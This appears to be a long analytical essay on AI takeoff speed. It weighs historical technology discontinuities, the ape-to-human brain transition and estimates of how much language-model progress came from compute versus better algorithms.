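The British engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the Great Eastern to carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refuelling. The ship weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) puts the Great Eastern 416 years ahead of an exponential trend by tonnage (a measure of cargo capacity) and 407 years ahead by weight. AI Impacts had no long record of ship sizes in general, so it based the trend on the Royal Navy's largest warships. This is reasonable for the years just before the Great Eastern's launch, because the biggest ship in the world in 1855, the liner Persia, was only slightly bigger than the biggest warship.

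But the warships' growth rate kept rising, so a hyperbola fits their growth better than an exponential does. If T is tonnage, 1 ÷ T³ fell roughly in a straight line that would reach zero in about 1869. T grows without limit as 1 ÷ T³ approaches zero, so this curve predicts ships of any size by 1869. By this measure the Great Eastern, launched in 1858, was 11 years early, the most possible for a ship launched that year. The same method applied to weight gives 13 years.

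Other choices give different answers. The table adds three choices to AI Impacts' two, using the same formula. The tonnages in the last row come from The Great Ocean Liners' *The Evolution of Size*.

| Earlier trend | Years ahead |
|---|---|
| Warships 1637–1855, straight line | about 1,800 |
| Warships 1637–1855, exponential | 416 |
| Warships 1839–1855, exponential | about 130 |
| Warships, hyperbola | 11 |
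| Brunel's two earlier Atlantic steamers, exponential | none |

The last row is the oddest. Brunel's Great Western of 1838 measured 1,340 gross tons and his Great Britain of 1845 measured 3,270. At that rate of growth, his next ship would have reached the Great Eastern's 18,915 tons in about 1859, and the Great Eastern was completed in 1860. Two ships are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that Brunel's ships kept growing at a rate the rest of the industry no longer matched.

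The hyperbola soon proved wrong. It reached infinity in 1869, but shipbuilders took about 40 years to build anything bigger than the *Great Eastern*. *Discontinuous Progress*, a separate study by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, estimates that the ship was about 40 years ahead in length, close to the 41 years that passed before a longer ship appeared. That 41-year gap is probably the most useful figure, because it doesn't depend on extrapolating a curve.

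The Great Eastern was not based on a new principle. Its iron hull mattered because wooden ships had reached their limit, and the longest wooden warships of the time strained until their seams opened. But Brunel and others had already built iron ships. His willingness to build so large set the Great Eastern apart, and that turned out to be a commercial mistake. The ship's first American voyage earned $120,000 when the owners had expected $700,000, and it ended up laying telegraph cables, including the record-breaking one of 1866.

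### Which measures jump

Size or height was rarely the main thing customers paid for in large ships, tall towers and high-flying shells. AI Impacts calls such measures "features" and separates them from measures of performance, which are closer to the purpose of the work. The figures below include jumps that were not robust.

| Kind of measure | Trends | Trends with a jump over 100 years | Jumps over 10 years, per trend |
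|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products, such as ship size | 16 | 11 | 4.6 |
| Technical features, such as superconducting temperature | 8 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Performance of products, such as cotton cleaned per day | 6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 0.6 |

One plausible reason is that many people compete to improve what customers pay for, so they take the available gains early, while a neglected feature can stay far below what is possible until someone takes an interest. This would support Christiano's view that progress is smoother where more money is at stake. The evidence is thin, though. The performance row has only six trends, and AI Impacts may have picked features because people had already noticed them jumping.

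Some of the most famous inventions caused no clear jump. Penicillin transformed the treatment of syphilis, but American deaths from the disease fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used penicillin widely. An earlier drug was very unpleasant but worked about as well. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was at most 10 to 25 years ahead of its predecessors, and American cotton production was growing just as fast before it. After the invention of the printing press, book production in western Europe began to double every 43 years instead of every 104, so the trend sped up without a sudden jump.

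Jumps often coincide with a shift to faster progress. Grace found 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, the first jump in a technology is a warning that more fast progress may follow. After the jump in superconductors, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year.

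A reader of Korzekwa's essay suggested that AI might resemble big ships and buildings more than lasers or nuclear weapons, because it may consist mostly of scaled-up versions of existing things. The reply was that building heights barely tracked the underlying technology, whereas the AI abilities people worry about are much more valuable than height, so developers have less reason to leave them unused.

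### A sample of fifty technologies

To avoid choosing technologies for their sudden jumps, Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, took 50 from a Wikipedia list of histories of technologies, which was presumably compiled for other reasons. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether it had ever advanced suddenly.

Of the 50 technologies on his list, Sempere found that 19 probably had sudden jumps, 13 might have and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the advances (24 per cent of the 50) big: those in aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, cars, transistors and the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. He guessed that a stricter study would confirm a third of these as large and robust, which leaves 4 in 50, or 8 per cent. A little evidence supports that guess, since AI Impacts had studied eight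 of the same technologies and confirmed large, robust jumps in three.

He estimated a yearly rate by counting how long each technology took to make its first big jump, starting from 1750 or the technology's beginnings, whichever was later. The average was 88 years, or roughly a 1 per cent chance each year, leaving out printing, which jumped too early to be counted this way. This rate applies only to technologies that eventually jump. For a technology he knew nothing else about, he multiplied the rate by a rounded 10 per cent and got 0.1 per cent a year, the same as AI Impacts' average.

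For AI, Sempere raised the chance of a large robust jump to 30 per cent, and the yearly rate, if such a jump is to happen, to 2 per cent. He said he had not done this in a principled way and might change his mind after more thought. Together, the two figures imply a chance of about 5.5 per cent in any given decade.

### How far to trust the counts

Sempere worried that someone interested in sudden advances would see too many of them, and he suggested pooling several people's judgements. At least one of the big jumps he counted looks doubtful. It is the type of transistor used in today's chips, but computation per dollar kept growing at almost the same rate when engineers introduced it. AI Impacts relies less on impressions, but its researchers also decided by eye which curve to fit and which jumps were robust.

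A broad field such as aviation contains many technologies, so it has more chances of a jump than a narrow one such as condoms. When a member of the AI Impacts team raised this, Sempere split his sample and found big jumps in 24 per cent of both the broad and the narrow fields. Medium jumps were more common in the broad fields, at 29 per cent compared with 10 per cent in the narrow ones. With only 50 cases, neither comparison is very reliable. A related objection, which is harder to answer, is that his 24 per cent covers the whole history of a technology, while the dispute about AI concerns only the approach to human-level ability. The chance of a jump in that period must be much lower, unless the period is special in some way.

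The number of sudden jumps found may depend more on the choice of measure than on the choice of technologies. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words. That was much faster than the week or more a ship took, but a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by sea. AI Impacts also measured how much information each technology could send and how far, and on that measure it found no jump between 1840 and 2015. The Eiffel Tower was roughly 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structures ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structures still standing at the time.

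Some jumps also reflect a burst of spending more than a better technique. The Manhattan Project cost far more than earlier research on explosives, and Brunel's backers paid for a ship that the market didn't need. In a 2020 discussion of Sempere's estimates, one participant argued that a burst of spending could not push AI far ahead of its trend. The largest projects then cost about $100 million, so even a secret $1 trillion programme would be only 10,000 times larger. OpenAI estimated that the compute used for the biggest AI systems was doubling every 3.4 months. At that pace, a 10,000-fold increase would put the programme less than four years ahead of the trend, which is too little to count as a jump.

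This calculation is correct, but it shows a weakness in the measure. If compute doubles every 3.4 months, it would have to jump by a factor of about 40 billion to be ten years ahead of its trend, so almost nothing in so fast a field could qualify as a discontinuity, however much it shocked people. Counting in years works for comparing bridges with ships, but it is a poor guide to how much time anyone would have to react.

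Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI and statistics, considers the distinction between sudden and gradual change nearly useless. He argues that with enough hindsight and archives, someone can find a smooth curve behind anything. Coronavirus cases also rose along a smooth curve, and a few specialists watched it happen. He would ask whether a change was sudden for the large groups that had to respond to it. European ships, for example, improved gradually, but the Aztecs encountered the improved ships all at once.

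Sempere replied that he had not gone looking for hidden continuity. He counted radar as a jump even though it improved in small steps over many versions during the Second World War, because massive state funding had made progress so fast. He noted that German submarines became far less effective once radar was in use. He also said that his 24 per cent would be too low if he had explained away some real jumps. This is a fair defence of his count, but Branwen's point is still a good one against any forecaster who treats "no discontinuity" as meaning "plenty of warning".

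Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague, doubts that base rates help much here. In a September 2021 conversation, he imagined aliens telling people in 1800 that new physics would one day make it possible to build a bomb that could destroy a city. He argued that records of boat and building sizes would have done almost nothing to help people estimate how powerful such a bomb could be, because that depends on the physics. Similarly, he said, someone who already knows that a shop is a bookshop has no reason to care what share of all shops sell books.

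Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, agreed that detailed knowledge should override a base rate, but thought forecasters still need a starting point. He would put the chance that a stranger keeps a fake skeleton at home at less than 10 per cent, then raise it sharply on learning that she runs a haunted house every Halloween. For a sudden jump in AI, he started from about 5 per cent and found no reason to change it much, since he saw no reason to think that the human brain is fundamentally different from existing neural networks. Bensinger expected something more unusual because humans learned to do particle physics and biochemistry with brains that had evolved without either.

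## From ape to human: a bigger brain or a new kind of brain?

Humans are the only known case of general intelligence, so both sides of the debate about AI often cite them. The human lineage split from that of chimpanzees about seven million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* offers a deliberately forced comparison. If the 500 million years since the Cambrian period correspond to the history of AI since 1955, the step from ape to human takes about a year.

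Alexander also writes that the number of neurons (nerve cells) roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee, and again from chimpanzee to human. The first step made little difference to the world, while the second produced a species that took it over. This is an odd example of a secret sauce, since a fourfold increase in neurons is a change in scale. It therefore matters whether the figure is right and what else changed.

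### Counting neurons

For years, textbooks gave the human brain 100 billion neurons without citing a source. Suzana Herculano-Houzel's *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009) reviews the results of a counting method that she developed with Roberto Lent. The method breaks brain tissue down into a liquid in which the cell nuclei float freely. Each cell has one nucleus, so researchers can stir the liquid, count the nuclei in small samples and estimate the total number of cells. A stain that marks neurons' nuclei shows what share of the cells are neurons.

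The counts revealed that brains grow differently in different groups of animals. If N is the number of neurons, brain mass grows roughly as

- N^1.55 in rodents;
- N^1.06 in primates.

Ten times as many neurons make a rodent's brain about 35 times heavier, but a primate's only about 11 times heavier, because primate neurons stay about the same size when there are more of them. A rodent brain weighing 1.5 kilograms, as much as a human's, would have 12 billion neurons. The primate rule, which Herculano-Houzel's group fitted without using human data, predicts 93 billion for a brain of that weight. The group counted 86 billion in the human brain. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, holds 19 per cent of them, a similar share to many other mammals. Herculano-Houzel concludes that the human brain is an enlarged primate brain with about the number of neurons one would expect.

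The widely cited estimate of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is based on four brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that so small a sample is compatible with a true average anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A second group used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion. Those brains were lighter, but 67 billion is still about a sixth below the roughly 80 billion that the primate rule predicts for their size. Neither study suggests that humans have unusually many neurons for a primate brain of that size.

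Herculano-Houzel also predicted, wrongly, that the human brain would have more neurons than any other. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives the elephant about 251 billion, three times the human number, though nearly all are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. The elephant's cortex has only 5.6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in the human cortex. But a 2014 study that used a different method estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex. Whales have no hands and cannot light fires, so this doesn't refute the idea that neurons matter, but it shows that having many of them is not enough to produce technology.

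A new principle may have appeared much earlier, near the origin of primates. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, compared 41 species and found that the cortex follows the same scaling rule in every group they studied except primates. They propose that a change in early primates stopped neurons from getting larger as the cortex gained more of them. This would have let the cortex gain many neurons with less growth in size, tens of millions of years before humans began doing science.

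### Was the step fourfold?

In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel gives estimates for extinct relatives of humans, based on their skull volumes. The table adds the living species.

| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rhesus monkey | 6.4 billion | Count |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | Prediction from the primate rule |
| *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus* | 27–35 billion | Skulls |
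| Earlier *Homo* species | 50–60 billion | Skulls |
| *Homo erectus* | 62 billion | Skulls |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals | 76–90 billion | Skulls |
| Modern human | 86 billion | Count |

Chimpanzees have about 4.4 times as many neurons as monkeys, and humans have about 3.1 times as many as chimpanzees. Goriely's lowest and highest averages for humans, 61 and 99 billion, would make the second ratio 2.2 or 3.5. In the cortex alone, humans have about 2.5 times as many neurons as chimpanzees, using the chimpanzee figure of six to seven billion in Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016). That ratio is also uncertain, since *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites three studies whose averages for the human cortex range from about 10 to 21 billion. Alexander's "quadrupling" is therefore about right for the increase from monkey to chimpanzee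 but too high for the increase from chimpanzee to human. The correction helps his argument, because the smaller increase had by far the larger effect.

However, his comparison leaves out extinct species. Chimpanzees are our cousins, not our ancestors, and the gap between us looks empty only because the species in between have died out. Fossil skulls show that the brain grew through many intermediate sizes. Neanderthals had about as many neurons as we do, and neither they nor the first modern humans built anything like a civilisation. Farming began only around 12,000 years ago, when brains had been at their present size for a few hundred thousand years. So the rapid growth of human technology can't have been caused by a jump in the number of neurons just before it.

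Food may have limited the growth of brains. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a billion neurons need about 6 kilocalories a day, so a human brain uses 516, a quarter of the body's total. A large ape with an extra 60 billion neurons would need another 360 kilocalories a day, which it would struggle to find on a raw diet. She argues that cooking made the largest brains possible because it yields more energy from the same food. If she is right, a technology removed the limit on scaling the brain.

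### Changes in genes and wiring

Several of the known genetic differences between humans and other apes seem to act mainly on brain size, though size was not the only thing that changed. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* cites experiments on lab-grown brain tissue in which one phase in the division of the cells that produce neurons lasted 17.5 hours in humans and 12.8 in chimpanzees. It also cites a proposal that these cells go through extra rounds of division early in human development. Each round doubles their number, so fewer than two extra rounds would triple it. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor* proposes that brains grew larger as the genome gained copies of one short stretch of DNA. In 2025, researchers at Duke University reported that mice given the human version of HARE5, a stretch of DNA that controls the activity of a nearby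 gene, grew brains about 6.5 per cent larger.

Other changes affect how neurons connect. Humans have extra, partial copies of the gene SRGAP2, and in mice one of these copies makes neurons form more connections, which mature more slowly. A bundle of fibres that links the brain's main language areas reaches much further into the temporal lobe in humans than in chimpanzees. People with a damaged copy of the gene FOXP2 have severe trouble with speech, and the human version of its protein differs from the chimpanzee's in two places. But Neanderthals shared those two differences, and nobody has shown that any one of these changes is enough to produce language.

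Deutsch reasoned from the small difference in DNA between humans and chimpanzees that a single idea might separate programmers from AGI. The genetic evidence so far points to many modest changes, some that enlarge the brain and others that alter its wiring. Both kinds happened over the same few million years, so comparing humans with chimpanzees can't show how much each contributed. Language may also have had precursors. In 2025, Mélissa Berthet and colleagues reported that wild bonobos, which are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are, combine calls so that one can modify the meaning of another.

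### The cultural explanation

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their power mainly to accumulated culture, and much less to what any individual can work out alone. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who starved in the Australian interior in 1861 while eating nardoo, a fern that is harmful unless properly prepared. The local people knew how to prepare it and lived there without difficulty. The explorers had brains no worse than anyone else's but lacked the knowledge that the locals had inherited.

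Experiments with apes support the same conclusion. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On problems about space, quantity and cause, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following a pointing hand, the children scored 74 per cent and the apes about half that. The results suggest that the ability to learn from others develops before the other human advantages. They don't show that adult humans and chimpanzees reason equally well alone, because the children were still very young.

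Culture could also turn a small change in ability into a large change in results. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, discusses this in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, drawing on simulations by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p and passes it on to one other person. The first failure comes, on average, at attempt number

1 ÷ (1 − p),

which is 10 when p is 0.9, 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. The same formula gives the growth of the neutron count in Fermi's pile below its threshold. If each person teaches two others, there is a threshold here too. A skill dies out when fewer than half the copies succeed and can spread when more than half do. One reader objected in the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that some skills are easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a group can keep might still rise smoothly. Ngo accepted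 the point but thought that accuracy matters more when one skill builds on another.

Henrich's account also explains why large brains took so long to have large effects. Knowledge takes time to accumulate, and does so faster in bigger, better connected populations. His account is also consistent with the evidence on brain size. In his view, useful culture gave an advantage to people who were good at learning it. This favoured larger brains, which could hold more culture.

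### Christiano's reply and Yudkowsky's answer

Christiano accepts that humans changed the world abruptly, but argues that natural selection had not been favouring the abilities that let them do so. Chimpanzees survive and breed for reasons that have little to do with technology, science or the accumulation of culture. Simple changes that would make them much better at all three might therefore have been available for a long time without being selected. Selection also doesn't favour traits for their benefit to distant descendants, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge that greatly benefits the group. Alexander compares this to a company that designs ever better products but has no sales department. When it opens one, sales jump from nothing to millions. Christiano says AI companies work on usefulness directly, so they should find such improvements as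 they go along.

He has even suggested that a mind no cleverer than a crow's might outdo humans at science and engineering if it were designed for them. If so, powerful AI would arrive sooner but more gradually.

Yudkowsky agrees that progress should look somewhat different when people aim for general ability, but he denies that it must therefore be smooth. Evolution produced humans by adding a limited number of genes to an ape, and those genes spread because they helped with things like chipping flint and outwitting other humans. Yet the resulting brain could learn to build a nuclear power station, which involves physics, chemistry and metallurgy that none of its ancestors had practised. He concludes that there must be modest changes that open up many fields at once, and that AI researchers may come across one. In his view, Christiano has shown only that the circumstances differ, and has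 then assumed that the difference removes the jump.

Yudkowsky is right that such changes exist, but for AI to jump in the same way, developers would also have to miss them for a long time. Ngo thinks this is quite possible, and gives only a 30 per cent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them in 1969. Developers also often train a system on something easy to measure and hope that more valuable abilities follow, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-3 to predict text. Those abilities are by-products, much as science was a by-product of selection for survival.

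Rohin Shah thinks this misplaces the disagreement. In the comments on Ngo's essay, he imagines studying physics for years and then learning abstract algebra quickly because of the mathematics he already knows. His ability in algebra would jump, but only because he had not tried to learn it before. Developers judge their systems by how useful they are, so even clumsy developers should make fairly steady progress in usefulness. In a thought experiment where someone breeds monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation, Shah expected a much smoother path than the human one, while Ngo leaned slightly the other way. Nobody can run the experiment, but Shah's position is stronger as long as developers test for the abilities that matter.

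The cultural explanation gives another reason to expect AI to differ. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that before culture, almost everything an animal learned died with it. Humans escaped this limit once they could pass on what they learned. AI training does not have the same limit, because developers can copy a trained network and keep improving it. Language models also learn from the written record from the start, whereas the first humans had to create their culture as they went. Even so, a model might suddenly become much better at using that record, or at adding to it.

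### Scale with a sudden effect

If size was the main cause, humans are an example of scaling with a sudden effect. Herculano-Houzel suggests that mental ability may rise much faster than the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination, and that it may have thresholds. The human case would then support the premise that performance can jump but weaken the premise that a jump needs a new principle. If language or copying made the difference, the cause was closer to a secret sauce, although humans may have needed a larger brain to use it. Yudkowsky's argument works either way, because he needs only a small change with wide effects. Alexander's contrast between scaling and secret sauce depends on which explanation is right, yet he uses the human case just before dismissing scaling as the wrong way to think about inventions.

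The human case proves that a brain made of ordinary primate parts can support science. But we can't tell from one case how often tripling a brain's size has this effect, and the case is subject to strong selection bias, since only a species that had made the step could ask about it. Christiano persuaded Alexander that the comparison deserves little weight, and Ngo's doubts about Christiano's reply moved Alexander only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

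The comparison also gives developers little reason to wait for a missing idea. GPT-3's hundredfold increase in parameters equals more than four successive threefold increases. Parameters are not neurons, and AI may have no such threshold. But if there is one, and size alone is enough to cross it, a company that keeps enlarging its models could cross it without knowing beforehand that it existed.

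## How much of AI's progress came from compute and how much from ideas

A company that enlarges a language model can forecast fairly well how accurately the model will predict text, but it cannot know beforehand which abilities the model will gain. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict each next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gave probability p to the token that came next, its error on that token is −ln p. The loss is the average of these errors, and e raised to the power of the loss is the perplexity. A perplexity of 7 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, the same as in a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

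### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss falls as a power of the number of parameters, the amount of text and the compute. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model reads in training. E is a floor. Text is partly unpredictable, so some error would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann's group estimated E at 1.69, A at 406, B at 411, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, though later researchers who refitted the data got somewhat different values. With these numbers, ten times as many parameters cut the second term by 54 per cent, and ten times as much text cuts the third by 48 per cent. The next cut of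 the same proportion takes another tenfold increase, so returns diminish much as they do under Wright's law.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan's group had advised putting most of any budget increase into a larger model. Hoffmann's group found that N and D should grow at about the same rate, and tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier Gopher used a similar amount of compute, but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann's formula for loss gives 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla did better on most tests. The improvement came from a new idea about how to scale a known design, so it could be counted as progress from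 either scaling or ideas.

### Effective compute

Researchers usually handle this by treating a better method as if it were extra compute. They define algorithmic efficiency as the number of times less compute a model needs than it would have needed with the methods of some base year. Then

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. Matching the newer model with 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations. Physical compute therefore tripled, better methods reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.3, and effective compute grew tenfold. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, as they did for the cost of solar modules. The base-10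 logarithms of 3 and 3.3 are about 0.48 and 0.52, so compute accounts for 48 per cent of the growth and methods for 52 per cent.

The split changes if the company measures the saving at the smaller budget. In Davidson's example, a model trained with 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ operations matches an old-style model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵. By this measure, methods account for a factor of 2.5, or 40 per cent of the gain, and compute accounts for the remaining factor of 4, or 60 per cent. Both calculations are correct, because part of the gain requires both the new methods and the larger budget and can't be assigned to either one alone.

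### How fast methods have improved

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI analysed more than 200 measurements of language models from 2012 to 2023. They added time to a scaling law and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. The plausible range for the halving time was five to fourteen months. They still concluded that growth in compute had contributed more to progress than better methods had.

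Compute and methods both improved steadily over those years, so their effects are hard to separate. The near tie between Wright's law and Moore's law has the same cause. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first put 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. Their model assumes that a score rises from 0 to 100 per cent along an S-shaped curve as a model's capability increases relative to the test's difficulty. This lets them combine tests that are too easy for some models with tests that are too hard for others.

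To isolate the effect of compute, they looked at three families of models from Meta, called LLaMA. Within each family, Meta had used the same data and methods at several sizes. Ho and colleagues wrote

capability = k × ln(compute) + b,

where k measures what extra compute buys and b measures the quality of the methods. On average k was 0.168, and among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) a year, which is about six.

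The capability of leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If better methods supplied 0.30 of that, they account for about 54 per cent of the increase. The remaining 0.25 corresponds to compute growing about 4.5-fold a year. This split is very uncertain because it depends on k. The first two LLaMA families imply efficiency gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, the third implies twentyfold, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also assumes, without the data to test it, that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every size.

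Other estimates vary even more, from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which attributes the spread mainly to a shortage of good data. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "several times a year."

### A study of 809 language models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided the credit among more causes in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They use "secret sauce" to mean a developer's private edge, such as data, techniques or engineering skill that let one company get more than its competitors from the same compute, rather than an idea that AI is missing. A company can have a large edge of this kind even if the technology works well without it. Their results bear on who leads in AI and why, and only indirectly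 on whether AI still lacks a principle.

They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They corrected each score for guessing, converted it to log-odds, ln(y ÷ (1 − y)), and fitted

log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + remainder.

Ten times the compute adds 0.79, which would lift a model from 50 per cent to 69 per cent. The period term is the same for all models released at about the same time and represents progress shared across the field. The company term is the same for all of a developer's models, and the remainder is specific to the individual model. Raising 10 to the power of a term divided by 0.79 gives the equivalent multiple of compute. The period term rose by 0.69 between early 2023 and late 2024, so shared progress was equivalent to a 7.5-fold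 increase in compute, or about 3.5-fold a year.

Among all 809 models, compute explains 32 per cent of the differences in score, while compute, date and company together leave 47 per cent unexplained. Company differences explain between 14 and 34 per cent, depending on which models the researchers include, and shared progress explains between 3 and 10 per cent. These percentages describe differences between models, not how the field advanced. Most of the models came out within two years of each other, so their dates could not explain much even if methods were improving quickly.

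Mertens and colleagues studied progress over time by comparing Meta's Llama 2 70B, the highest-scoring model of the first period, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the highest-scoring model of the last. They also compared the first model to pass 15 per cent on the test with the smallest later model from a major developer to do so. The table shows how much each cause added to the log-odds.

| Cause | Best models: 30.2% to 84.6% | Smallest models above 15%: 16.6% to 18.0% |
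|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company edge | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute alone accounts for more than the whole improvement in the best models. Mertens and colleagues estimate that it contributed 77 per cent of the best model's performance in the first period and 88 per cent in the last. At the low end, all of the improvement came from better methods, because the later model used a fiftieth as much compute as the earlier one.

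The result for the best models depends on an unusual pair, Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a stronger model than Llama 2, in March 2023, so the comparison starts below the real frontier. OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, which makes the increase 5,000-fold in nineteen months. At the rate implied by *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, compute would have grown about elevenfold in that time. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is ten times too high, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to 2.1, still most of the total. Compute also remained the main cause when the researchers repeated the analysis without any models that relied on such estimates.

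The factor of 7.5 for shared progress is also less certain than it seems. Nearly all the measured gain came in one step, since the period term was already as high in late 2023 and early 2024 as it was a year later. Among major developers alone, the factor is about 2.2, which is statistically consistent with no shared progress.

For small models, Mertens and colleagues estimate that the most efficient developers, Nvidia and Microsoft, got about 60 times as much from their compute as small developers did. But even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th. A lasting secret should help all of a company's models, so this spread suggests that efficiency depends heavily on each model's purpose and training.

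Part of this efficiency comes from compute used earlier to train other models. The small model in the table, Nvidia's Minitron 4B, is a cut-down version of a larger model, and Nvidia trained it to imitate that larger model's output. The calculation leaves out the compute used to train the original. Ho and colleagues excluded such imitators from their own estimate for this reason. With small developers included, the compute needed to pass 15 per cent fell 8,000-fold rather than 50-fold, or roughly 60-fold a year. *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a similar rate, also for matching what older models could do. Reproducing a known result with less compute is evidently much easier than improving on the best result, and a forecast of transformative AI should use the slower rate.

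### Ideas that pay only at large scale

Better methods help large models more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) started with an earlier estimate that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the best-known innovations of those years from small models to measure each one's effect. Together, these innovations improved efficiency by less than a factor of 10, and others described in the literature contributed less than another factor of 10.

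They found the missing factor when they trained networks of different sizes. The advantage of transformers over LSTMs, which most earlier language models used, widened as compute grew. With that effect included, they could account for a factor of about 6,900. Most of it came from the switch to transformers, but the change from Kaplan's balance of parameters and text to Hoffmann's was also worth more at larger scales.

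Suppose the loss above the floor falls as C^(−a) with the old design and C^(−b) with the new one, where C is compute. To match the new design, the old one needs compute proportional to C^(b/a), so the new design's compute advantage grows as C^(b/a − 1). If b is 10 per cent larger than a, a millionfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about four. Compute in AI has grown by many factors of ten, so small differences in exponent matter a great deal.

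This result partly supports the secret sauce argument. One idea contributed more than all the small improvements combined, as proponents of the argument would expect. But the idea gave only a modest gain on small models, and the rest of its benefit came as companies built larger models over the following years. Its discovery therefore didn't cause an immediate jump as large as its eventual contribution.

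Measured progress also depends on the developer's scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that efficiency increased by a factor of tens of thousands for developers who kept up with the largest budgets, while for those with small models it improved at a rate closer to that of hardware. They add that limits on compute, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, could slow the discovery of better methods as well as their use.

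*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the problem as a choice between formulas. The usual method assumes that C = A × T, where C is now capability, T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms, and it calculates A as C ÷ T. An extreme alternative is

C = min(A, T) × T,

in which good algorithms are useless until there is enough compute for them. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100, and raising A to 1,000 changes nothing. Raising T to 100 instead lifts capability to 10,000. Someone using the first formula would conclude that algorithms had improved tenfold, although nobody had touched them.

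The same paper also gives a less discouraging explanation for what Gundlach's group found. Perhaps researchers developed methods suited to large models because compute was growing, and would have looked for different ones if it had not been. The measurements cannot rule this out, since nobody has observed the field with constant compute. Davidson thinks the bias is small in practice. He guesses that companies compare their new methods with methods only a few months old, and compute does not grow much in that time.

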